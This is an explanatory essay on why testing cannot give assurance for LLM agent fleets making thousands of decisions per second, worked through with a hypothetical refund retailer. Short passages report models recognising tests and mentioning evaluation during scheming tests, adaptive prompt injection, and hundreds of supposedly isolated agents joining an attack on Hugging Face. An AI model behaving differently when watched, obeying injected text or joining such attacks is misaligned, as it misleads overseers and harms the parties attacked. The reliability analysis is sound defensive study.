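# The limits of testing for AI agent systems that make thousands of decisions per second

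## What these systems are and what assurance has to show

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools that may run code, look up an order, send an email or move money. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, defines agents in nearly the same way. One person can watch one agent, but an organisation can run thousands of copies in parallel, and no staff of ordinary size can read everything those copies do.

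Engineers use "assurance" to mean justified confidence that a system does what its operator requires, and also the work of collecting evidence for that confidence. For most software, much of the evidence comes from testing, in which someone runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. Tests give direct evidence about those inputs and only indirect evidence about all others. This gap may be modest for a system that handles a few hundred cases a day, but a system that makes 2,000 decisions per second handles as many cases in eight minutes and twenty seconds as there are in a test set of a million examples.

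### Systems that reach this volume

Several kinds of software passed this rate before anyone built agents on language models. An authorization engine checks each request for data or a service against access rules, then allows or refuses it. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) reports that the engine at Amazon Web Services runs over a billion times per second. Trading systems place and cancel orders on exchanges, and one caused heavy losses for the American broker Knight Capital in 2012. Banks' fraud-scoring systems rate card payments before the money moves. These systems are fast because each decision takes little computation.

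Language-model agents are slow, so a fleet of them reaches high volume only by running many at once. A hypothetical online retailer, for example, might use agents that handle refund requests and together make 2,000 decisions per second. Sreenivasa (2026), in *Held While Waiting*, timed agents on a public benchmark of retail customer service, in which a simulated customer talks to the agent. The agents waited a median of 2.7 seconds for each reply from the model, and 90% of waits were between 1.7 and 6.5 seconds. In separate calibration calls, the medians were 4.23 seconds for the model and 0.97 seconds for a tool. Together these come to about five seconds, which is a reasonable round figure for each decision by the refund agents.

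Little's law, a basic result about queues, gives the size of the fleet. The average number of jobs in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time per job. With 2,000 decisions per second at 5 seconds each, the retailer needs 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 agents working at once, on average.

The law uses the mean time, not the median, so a few very slow calls can have a large effect. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, tool calls took 16.8 seconds on average, although 70% of Claude's calls took under one second. Refund agents with similar tools would need around 40,000 instances to handle the same volume. Whole tasks vary even more. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports requests that took from seconds to several hours across ten agent applications.

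Ten thousand simultaneous agents is a large but not unusual number. Sreenivasa estimates that 1,000 conversations keep only 2 to 15 of the operator's processor cores busy, because the agents spend nearly all their time waiting for the model. At that rate, 10,000 would need 20 to 150 cores, plus the hardware that runs the model. The operator would reach the limit on open sessions sooner. Amazon's agent platform allows 5,000 per account by default, or 2,500 in most regions.

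### How much agents already do

The refund setting is fairly ordinary. The Australian retailer Kogan already runs a customer-service agent, and iTnews' *Kogan taps AI agent to handle customer service* lists returns and warranty problems among its strong uses. The email-security company Abnormal AI is one of the few firms to publish a daily count of agent activity. Its *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* gives a figure that nobody outside the firm has checked, and that equals less than one investigation per second. Even at ten tool calls per investigation, that would be about nine calls per second. The invented retailer's volume is well above anything that such figures document for language-model agents.

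Better evidence exists on how agent use is changing. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. All use the Model Context Protocol, the leading open standard for connecting agents to tools. Monthly downloads of these tools rose from 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Tools that change something outside the agent, rather than just reading or analysing data, grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of tool packages able to make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in about a year.

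However, download counts record installations, not tool calls, and Stein concedes that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. They are decent evidence that agents are gaining the means to act, but they only weakly indicate how many actions agents take.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gathered data from people who build agents. Of the 86 systems in the study that were in production or in pilot, 26% served between tens of thousands and over a million users a day, while 43% served hundreds. Respondents came largely through the researchers' own networks and events, so the percentages may not apply to agents in general. The findings on supervision are more relevant to assurance. Builders reported that 68% of the systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. If the refund agents stopped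 for a person after every ten decisions, the retailer would need staff for 200 interventions per second. The practices that now keep many agents reliable are unworkable at this volume, so the retailer needs other evidence that its agents are reliable.

### The terms, with the refund fleet as the example

| Term | Meaning | In the refund fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | One choice by the system that takes effect outside it | An agent approves a refund of $40, or calls the tool that cancels an order |
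| Failure | A decision that breaks a stated requirement, whether or not anyone notices | An agent refunds a coat that the customer kept, against the retailer's rules |
| Failure probability, *p* | The chance that a single decision drawn from live use is a failure | At *p* = 0.000001, one decision in a million breaks a rule, on average |
| Failure budget | The number of failures per day or year that the operator has decided to tolerate | The retailer accepts one wrong payment a year |
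| Example-based test | A chosen input with an expected output or a pass criterion | A request 45 days after delivery, under a 30-day policy; expected output: refuse |
| Oracle | Whatever decides if an output is correct: a person, a rule, a reference program or another model | An experienced clerk reads the case and marks the agent's answer right or wrong |
| Property | A statement that must hold for every decision or sequence of decisions | The refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid |
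| Runtime monitor | A component that observes the running system and reports or blocks violations | A program adds up the refunds on each order and stops a payment that would exceed the price |
| Proof | A machine-checked demonstration that a program or model satisfies a specification (properties in a form precise enough for a program to check) for all inputs that its assumptions cover | A demonstration that the adding-up program never lets an excess payment through, provided the order records are correct |

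These definitions are stricter than everyday usage in two ways. First, a failure counts even if nobody notices it. Many refund failures will stay hidden because a customer who receives money by mistake has little reason to report it, so complaints give the retailer a poor estimate of *p*. Second, a failure must violate a stated requirement. If the retailer never wrote down that agents must not refund a gift card twice, a double refund is not a failure under this definition, even if the retailer didn't want it. Tests, monitors and proofs based on the written requirements will not detect it either.

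A failure rate also depends on whether it is counted per decision or per conversation. The customer-service conversations that Sreenivasa measured had a median of nine steps. If each step is a decision with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a nine-step conversation is about nine in a million. A retailer who reads a supplier's rate per decision as a rate per customer conversation will therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about nine.

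### From a probability to a number of failures

At 2,000 decisions per second, the refund fleet makes 172.8 million decisions a day and about 63 billion a year. The expected number of failures is the number of decisions multiplied by *p*, the probability that a decision fails.

| Failure probability per decision | Failures per day, on average | Failures per year, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 172,800 | 63 million |
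| 1 in a million | 173 | 63,000 |
| 5.8 in a billion | 1 | 365 |
| 1.6 in 100 billion | 0.003 | 1 |

An agent that gets 99.9999% of its decisions right would be remarkable by most standards, but the retailer would still have 173 failures to deal with every day. At the same accuracy, a fleet with a hundredth of the volume would have fewer than two a day.

These figures are averages, so they are the same however the failures are spread over time. Spread evenly, 173 failures a day would come about eight minutes apart, but there is little reason to expect an even spread. Many agents run on the same underlying model, as Stein points out, and one bad update can reach all of them together. A fault that made every decision in the refund fleet wrong would produce 173 failures in less than a tenth of a second. A retailer that sets its failure budget only as a yearly total has not said whether it could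 survive a year's failures in one afternoon.

### How the budget depends on harm

No general standard sets what *p* should be, because the acceptable number of failures depends on what a failure does. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* says the need for live checks grows with the stakes of an action, how hard the action is to undo, and the agent's affordances (what its design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions). These factors also affect how many failures an operator can accept.

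Reversibility alone is not enough to sort the refund fleet's decisions, because irreversible decisions differ in their stakes. The framework classes both sending communications and initiating financial transactions as irreversible, and rightly so, since the retailer cannot unsend an email or count on getting money back from a stranger's account. The retailer might tolerate thousands of clumsily worded apologies a day, because each does almost no harm. But an email promising a refund that the policy excludes may bind the retailer, and Partnership on AI counts communications that can trigger legal liability as high-stakes. Messages alone therefore need at least two error budgets.

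In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) similarly argue that firms should concentrate monitoring on high-stakes deployments. They claim, without offering data, that engineering budgets currently determine what firms monitor, but their recommendation does not depend on this claim.

Testing can be enough for the clumsy messages. Suppose the retailer tolerates 5,000 clumsy messages a day and, for simplicity, that every decision is a message. That limit allows about one bad message in 35,000. A random sample of 100,000 live messages would contain about three bad ones at that rate, and many more if the agents were much worse than the limit allows. The retailer still needs a sample that resembles live traffic and an oracle that recognises bad wording. It does not need a proof, because if its estimate is somewhat wrong, the only result is that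 some more customers read an awkward sentence.

Suppose the retailer tolerates one wrong irreversible payment a year. Spread over all 63 billion yearly decisions, that allows a failure probability of 1.6 in 100 billion per decision, as in the table. But the retailer should count only the decisions that are irreversible payments, and most are not. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Claude-based agents, Anthropic found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. With the same share, the refund fleet would take about 1.4 million irreversible actions a day, and one failure a year among them would allow a probability of two in a billion per action, which is 125 times less demanding. The true share for a refund business is surely higher, since its job is to pay people, and the 0.8% rests on Claude's own labelling of traffic from a single provider. Sorting decisions by harm still looks like an easy way for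 the retailer to make its target less demanding.

The target is still too hard to test in the same way. At the budgeted rate of two failures in a billion, a random sample of 100,000 irreversible payments has about one chance in 5,000 of containing a failure, so the retailer should expect every test to pass. Even if the agents fail a hundred times more often than the budget allows, there is a 98% chance that every test will pass.

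## Working out how many tests a failure target needs

We can calculate how many decisions the retailer would need to test, instead of 100,000, by starting from the best possible result, in which every decision passes.

### The bound from a clean run

Suppose the retailer tests *n* decisions, drawn at random from live use, and finds no failures. If each decision fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, one test passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

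(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system passes all *n* tests, engineers say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 3/*n*, because at any higher probability a run without failures would have had less than a 5% chance. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multipliers for software that performs safety functions. To show that such software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, an assessor needs 30,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, or 46,000 for 99%.

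| Passed tests, with no failures | Highest *p* still plausible at 95% confidence | Failures this leaves room for in the refund fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 52,000 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 518 a day |
| 518 million | 5.8 in a billion | 1 a day |
| 190 billion | 1.6 in 100 billion | 1 a year |

If the agents pass all 10,000 cases in the suite, the retailer still cannot tell whether they are very good or fail 52,000 times a day.

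If the retailer counts only irreversible payments, still 0.8% of decisions, a target of one failure a year requires 1.5 billion passed tests instead of 190 billion. That is still 15,000 times the sample of 100,000.

Test data that includes a failure can still support a target, but it takes more tests. The same binomial calculation gives a bound of 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two, so a retailer that finds one failure needs about 820 million tests in total to support a target of one failure a day. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies this exact binomial bound to the error rate of language models that act as judges.

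### Running time and judging

Running the tests may take a feasible amount of time, even though so many are needed. Let *K* be the fleet's decision rate and *T* the period in which the retailer accepts one failure. The fleet makes *KT* decisions in that period, so the target is *p* = 1/(*KT*), and the bound requires 3*KT* passed tests. At live speed the fleet completes *K* tests per second, so the tests take 3*KT*/*K* = 3*T*, regardless of the decision rate.

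Showing that a fleet fails less than once a day takes three days of running without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once a year takes three years. These times are the same for a fleet that makes 20 decisions per second. The retailer can collect the three days without risking money by shadow testing, which means running a new version on live inputs and comparing its outputs without letting them take effect. Three years is too long to wait, but the retailer could finish in 30 days by running more agents, about 365,000 at once, to make 73,000 decisions per second.

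A person or a program must also judge each output. Judging is the scarce resource at high volume because the number of outputs, 3*KT*, does grow with the rate. For one failure a day, the slower fleet needs 5.2 million judgements and the refund fleet needs 518 million. A person who took one minute over each of the 518 million would need nearly 1,000 years without a break. If the judge is a language model that takes as long as the agents do, the retailer needs a second fleet as large as the first.

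Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, measured how much checking answers slows testing, using a control algorithm that was already in service. Running the algorithm alone, the test system completed about a million cases per second on each processor core. When it also checked each answer against an executable formal specification, the rate fell to 320, because checking took nearly all the computing time.

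Even so, 320 cases per second is fast enough to be useful. A 32-core machine running at that speed on each core would get through 518 million cases in about 14 hours, so a small program with a precise specification could be tested to the one-a-day target overnight. Parts of the refund fleet's job can be tested this way, since a program can check in microseconds whether a refund exceeds the price. Such a program can't decide whether a customer's story about a damaged coat justified an exception, so the retailer has no fast oracle for decisions that depend on such judgements.

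### Butler and Finelli's case against testing alone

The best-known statement of the problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), by two NASA researchers concerned with aircraft. The paper treats a program as a black box that receives *K* inputs per unit of time and fails on each with constant probability *p*. The chance of at least one failure by time *t* is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), which is very close to 1 − e^(−*Ktp*).

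Their example was a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, so its mean time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. In the quickest test they considered, engineers run multiple copies until one fails.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion hours (1.14 million years) |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
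| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that costs would rarely allow more than ten copies. A test that stops at the first failure is also unreliable. If it is set to reject a good system 5% of the time, it will accept a system ten times worse than the requirement more than half the time. Waiting for a third failure cuts the chance of accepting that worse system to about 2%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

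The refund fleet is in a better position because it already consists of 10,000 copies and its target is less strict. One failure a year across 10,000 agents is about one per 88 million agent-hours, which is still in the range Butler and Finelli call "ultrareliable" (less than one failure per 10 million hours). One failure a day is about four per million agent-hours, well inside their "moderate" range. Their argument therefore applies to the retailer's yearly limit on wrong payments, but much less to a daily limit.

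Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut, the reliability growth model. Engineers test a program until it fails, fix the bug, and repeat. They then fit a curve to the falling failure rate to predict the reliability of the latest version without testing that version at length. Butler and Finelli tried this on data that Nagel and Skrivan had published in 1982 for six programs. In the program labelled A1, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.00077 after six. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these probabilities implies that each fix divides the failure probability by about four.

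For an aircraft system that reads ten inputs per second, the one-in-a-billion target is 2.8 failures per million billion inputs. According to the fitted line, program A1 would reach that target after 23 fixes. But an engineer can fix a bug only after seeing it, and the 23rd bug would appear on average once in 107 trillion inputs. Waiting for that bug alone would take 340,000 years. For the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

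The same line gives a more plausible answer for refunds. If the agents improved as program A1 did, they would reach one failure a day after 13 fixes, and the last of the 13 bugs would appear about once in 77 million decisions. That would take substantially fewer than 518 million tests, but it assumes that a line through six points stays straight while the failure probability falls by another five orders of magnitude. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to trust a model in the ultrareliable range just because it had worked in the moderate range.

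Later evidence also suggests that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports the debugging of a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing raised the estimated mean time to the next failure less than fourfold. The estimate was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and 40 failures, and 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds and 130 failures.

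Littlewood's explanation is that frequent faults cause failures soonest, so engineers remove them first and are left with faults that are harder to find and less worth finding. In data on large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A single user could ignore such a fault, but ten thousand agents running all year would hit it about twice a year, which exceeds a budget of one.

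Safety standards also differ on how far to rely on statistical evidence. The avionics guidance quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* offers no help with models that predict reliability from development data, on the grounds that they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

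Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting their one-in-a-billion target takes 1.14 million years of testing for a system that receives ten inputs per second, 32 years for one that receives an input every hour, and 16 days for one that receives an input every month. They cautioned that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

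For refunds, the exception would cover a small shop whose agent makes one decision an hour. The shop could realistically test for the same target as the retailer, fewer than one failure a year, because it would need only 26,280 passed tests. One agent could run them in a day and a half at five seconds each, and one person could judge them in about eleven working weeks at a minute each.

### What a clean record lets the retailer expect

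Bayesian inference gives the chance that the fleet will operate through next year without a failure, which the 3/*n* bound on *p* does not. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of *p* was before the test, and revises that prior using the results.

If the prior treats every value of *p* as equally plausible, the chance that the next *m* decisions will all pass after *n* passed tests is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). When *m* equals *n*, this is almost exactly one half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise found that a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for as many again.

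Even a good track record gives limited assurance. After three years without a failure, the retailer can claim with 95% confidence that it averages fewer than one failure a year, but the chance that the fourth year will also be failure-free is only three in four. To be 95% sure of a failure-free year, the retailer would first need 19 years without a failure.

The retailer needs fewer tests if it has grounds for a stronger prior. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else.

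Suppose the retailer is 90% confident, before testing, that its agents fail at most a tenth as often as the target rate *b*. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 90% chance that *p* is *b*/10 and a 10% chance that it is slightly above *b*. The odds that the agents meet the target are then 9 to 1 before testing, and they must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. A run of *n* tests with no failures is e^(0.9*bn*) times as likely if *p* is *b*/10 as if it is slightly above *b*, so it multiplies the odds by that factor. The odds reach 19 to 1 when *n* = 0.83/*b*. For a target of one failure a day, this is 143 million tests instead of 518 million.

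If the retailer starts with 50% confidence, the same calculation gives 3.3/*b*, or 565 million tests, so the prior doesn't reduce the number of tests. The method is therefore valuable to an assessor who is already nearly convinced. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the road testing needed for self-driving cars to a feasible amount.

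Justifying the 90% for the refund fleet would take evidence that fewer than one decision in 1.7 billion goes wrong, and getting that evidence is about as hard as running the test it is supposed to shorten. A proof might provide it for a small component, such as the program that adds up refunds, but it is hard to think of anything that could do so for a language model's judgement of customers' stories.

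### Why a fix restarts the count

Suppose the agents pass 400 million tests and then refund the same gift card twice, which a written rule forbids. The engineers change the agents' instructions, and the double refund no longer happens. Fixing the one known fault does not by itself justify resuming the count at 400 million.

But the 400 million passes came from the old version, and the change may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood points out that there is no upper limit on the harm a bad fix can do, and that the record before the fix is no evidence of how good the fix was. He conservatively advises treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free running since the last fix. *Safety Case Templates* likewise requires the evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software.

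This rule may be too strict for a conventional program when an engineer can show that a changed line affects only one calculation. It suits language-model agents rather well, because a new sentence in the instructions is part of the input to every decision, and nobody can tell from reading it which decisions it will alter. Replacing the underlying model changes even more. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for carrying some evidence across a change, but the retailer would have to defend the assumptions behind them, such as that the change was an improvement.

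The strict rule also limits what the retailer can claim about a fleet it updates often. If the retailer changes its agents every week, no version runs live for more than seven days. Seven days without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure every 2.3 days, and the retailer can make that claim only on the last day before the next update. To support a stronger claim, the retailer has to update less often, test each version faster than live speed before release, or find a different kind of evidence.

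### What the bound assumes

The calculation is valid only if the tests are independent, *p* stays constant, the test inputs follow the same distribution as live inputs, and the oracle catches every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood say an assessor must establish all four conditions, and they doubt that people who simply "put in the numbers" have usually done so.

Tests that repeat one another are not independent. If the retailer replays 5.2 million recorded cases a hundred times each, and the agents handle a given case the same way every time, it has 518 million passes but only 5.2 million pieces of evidence. The bound is then 100 failures a day. Decisions in the same conversation also depend on one another, because a misunderstanding at the second step can cause an error at the seventh. For software that returns to a fixed starting state, Ladkin and Littlewood treat the whole sequence of inputs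 between two restarts as one input. The retailer can similarly count each conversation as one test, as long as the agents carry no memory from one conversation to the next.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long test. If failures come in clusters, a test can easily fall between two of them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that the assumption makes little difference in some assessments but has too large an effect to ignore in others.

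The assumption that *p* is constant is doubtful for similar reasons. Three days without a failure in March are poor evidence about the week after Christmas, when the mix of requests changes and staff may have just loaded a new returns policy. Butler and Finelli note that if *p* varies with time, engineers must estimate it separately for each period of interest, which takes more testing.

Even a very large test may not support a failure target if its inputs differ from live use. Littlewood describes how the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, went through about 46,000 test demands. If those tests had been statistically representative of real demands, they would have supported a failure probability of one in 10,000 at 99% confidence. They were not, and the experts who weighed all the evidence, including an analysis of the code, accepted a claim of only one in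 1,000.

The assumption about the oracle is the one most likely to fail for the refund fleet, although a simple calculation makes the problem look small. If the oracle misses 5% of failures at random, it detects failures at a rate of 0.95*p*. A clean run then shows that 0.95*p* is below 3/*n*, so *p* is below 3.16/*n*. The retailer therefore needs 546 million tests instead of 518 million, about 5% more.

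The share of failures the oracle misses will rise above 5% if the retailer fixes the failures it finds. Suppose the agents begin with 1,000 failures a day and the oracle cannot detect 50 of them, perhaps because it accepts the same forged receipts that the agents do. Once the engineers find and fix the other 950, the oracle misses every failure that remains. The agents could then pass 518 million tests, or 190 billion, and still make 50 wrong payments a day.

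Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, analysed the general case of unobserved failures. They found that testing can still bound *p* at very low values, but that assessors cannot always be as confident in the bound as they would like without very strong assumptions about how errors are detected, which they thought unlikely to hold in practice. In the refund fleet, more passes would make the retailer surer only about the failures that its oracle can recognise, which do not include forged receipts.

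An oracle can also wrongly flag correct decisions, which creates work for reviewers. If it flagged one correct decision in 100,000, a test of 518 million would produce about 5,200 false alarms, and the retailer could not call the run clean until someone had examined them all. The reviewers should also record whether each real failure was a wrongful refusal or a wrongful payment, because the retailer has very different limits for the two. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that count a classifier's failures without separating false alarms from missed hazards, and showed that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A refund log that combines both kinds of failure has the same defect.

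## Choosing test cases that resemble live decisions

The 3/*n* bound applies to live decisions only if the test cases follow the same distribution as live inputs. Engineers call that distribution the operational profile: the kinds of input and situation that a system meets in live use, and how often each one occurs. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the failure probability as a sum over all possible inputs:

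*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) × *F*(*x*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of live inputs that are *x*, and *F*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. If the agent may answer the same input differently each time, *F*(*x*) is the chance that it fails on *x*. Testing gives information about *F* but not about *P*, which depends on the customers.

### Why the mix of cases matters

Suppose that 95% of the refund fleet's decisions concern routine returns, where the agents fail once in a million decisions, and 5% concern claims of damage, where they fail once in 10,000. The overall failure rate is then 5.95 in a million, or 1,028 failures a day. A test suite in which only 1% of cases are damage claims would yield an estimate of 1.99 in a million, or 344 a day. Adding more cases in the same proportions would make the retailer more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

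Zhao describes the same problem in a real model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Its estimated reliability therefore depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two. The paper that presents the estimation method, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), takes the operational profile as given and leaves deriving one from real use to later research.

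The retailer can at least start from its own logs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing inputs into groups by features that predict difficulty, then counting how often each group occurs. For refunds, these features might be the reason for the return, the price, the language and the number of days since delivery.

Frequencies estimated from a log are reliable for common groups but poor for rare ones. A kind of request that never appears in a random sample of a million logged decisions could still make up three in a million live decisions, or 518 a day. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) questions whether agents have a fixed profile at all, because they may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time. The refund agents have a fixed set of tools, but their customers can type anything.

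Testing with deliberately difficult cases is still useful for finding faults. Zhao calls this debug testing and contrasts it with acceptance testing, which estimates how the system will perform in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the two approaches on OpenAI's models. It looks at 13 cases in which a type of bad behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new release. Prompts that had caused trouble before predicted the direction of the change in 7 of the 13, about what chance would give, while a uniform sample of ordinary conversations predicted it in 12.

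### How live use departs from the tests

A test suite that matches live use when it is run can stop matching it later, because inputs drift. If damage claims rise from 5% to 15% of the refund fleet's decisions after Christmas, failures rise from 1,028 to 2,739 a day, although the agents have not changed. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of bad behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the models during those deployments, so changes in use may explain only part of the variation. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists drift detection among the unsolved problems.

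Some customers will also search for inputs that make the agents fail. Suppose the agents wrongly pay out on one odd wording that appears by chance in one of every 10 billion decisions. A test of 518 million random decisions has about a 5% chance of including that wording, and in ordinary use the retailer would make one wrong payment every two months. If a customer discovers the wording and posts it on a forum, a thousand people may use it the next day.

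Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an agent will read. Two papers from 2025, both cited in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), report that defences against it are broken by adaptive attackers, who adjust the text to get past a particular defence. No random sample, however large, can bound the failures such an attacker causes, because the attacker makes *P*(*x*) large exactly where *F*(*x*) is 1.

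An update has the opposite effect, changing *F* but not *P*. It restarts the count of passed tests, and the tests that follow may not detect any damage it caused. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added to the company's coding agent in April 2026, that limited the length of its messages. The company had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no decline. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Tests that miss a 3% drop have very little chance of detecting a rise from one failure in a million to two.

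Anthropic also reports a bug that made the agent keep losing its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. Code review, automated tests and use by the company's own staff all failed to catch it. A refund test that runs each conversation without a pause would miss a similar bug, even if its requests matched the live mix perfectly.

A model may also be able to tell test cases from live ones. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every conventional test as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. The clues were mostly simple, such as exam-style questions.

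A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently in one. However, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included unprompted references to being evaluated in 27% of samples from tests of whether it would scheme against its operators, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A refund request from "Jane Doe" of 1 Test Street might therefore get more careful treatment than a genuine one. The retailer can avoid most such clues by building its tests from real conversations. When Williams and colleagues did this, the model classified 5.12% of the resulting conversations as tests, nearly the same share as for real use.

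### Why 10,000 agents are not 10,000 trials

Agents can also fail together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined a single attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The refund agents could fail together for more ordinary reasons, because they all rely on the same model, instructions and order database. Sharing a model does not by itself invalidate the statistics. If the version stays fixed and each agent gets its own randomly chosen case, 10,000 decisions are 10,000 independent trials of that version under the day's conditions, but they sample only one day's conditions.

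Suppose that on one day in 100 the order database wrongly marks many items as returned, and one decision in ten is then a failure, while on all other days the agents make no mistakes. The long-run failure probability is one in 1,000. If the retailer tests 10,000 decisions on a single day, it has a 99% chance of seeing no failures, and the 3/*n* bound would then put *p* below 3 in 10,000, less than a third of the true value. Testing a million decisions on the same day would leave the chance of seeing no failures at 99% and move the bound even further from the true value, to 3 in a million.

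Statisticians express this loss of information as an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise estimate. For *n* trials, the effective sample size is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two trials. In the database example, ρ is about 0.1.

| Correlation between outcomes, ρ | Independent trials that 10,000 decisions are worth |
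|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 10 |

The effective number of agents cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many the retailer adds. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine language models that judged the same items. Their average correlation was 0.391, so no panel of such models could be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. These were different models, and copies of one model would presumably agree even more often on the same case.

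Counting repeated runs of the same case as separate cases can change a test's conclusion. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models each read safety information about nine chemicals ten times, which gave 267 usable runs. The effective sample size was between 9 and 267. When they counted by chemical instead of by run, they could no longer tell whether a majority vote of the three models was less reliable than the best model alone.

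Agents that exchange messages may also influence one another's test results. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, had eight copies of one model discuss a budget for 30 rounds, then gave them an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers had shifted about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies that had not talked. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each group of interacting agents counts as one observation.

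Part of the shift also appeared in copies that wrote alone for the same number of rounds, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Questionnaire answers are also weak evidence of how often agents issue wrong refunds. The advice on counting is still sound, and it would apply to the retailer if its agents read each other's notes on customers. In that case a thousand test conversations might count as one trial, and the retailer would have to run separate groups, each with its own notes, to get more trials.

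### Generating and comparing cases

People who write test cases by hand include only the situations they think of. Property-based testing gets around this by having a program generate the cases. For the refund agents it would work as follows:

1. An engineer writes a property, such as "the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid".
2. A program generates thousands of random orders and customer messages, with different prices, discounts, gift cards and earlier refunds.
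3. The agents handle each case in a copy of the shop's systems where no money moves, and the program checks the property.
4. When a case fails, the program shrinks it by removing one element at a time, and keeps each removal after which the case still fails.

A failing case with seven items, two discount codes and eleven messages might shrink to one $40 coat, an earlier $30 refund and a customer who asks for the full price back. In the smaller case, an engineer can see at once that the agents ignored the earlier refund.

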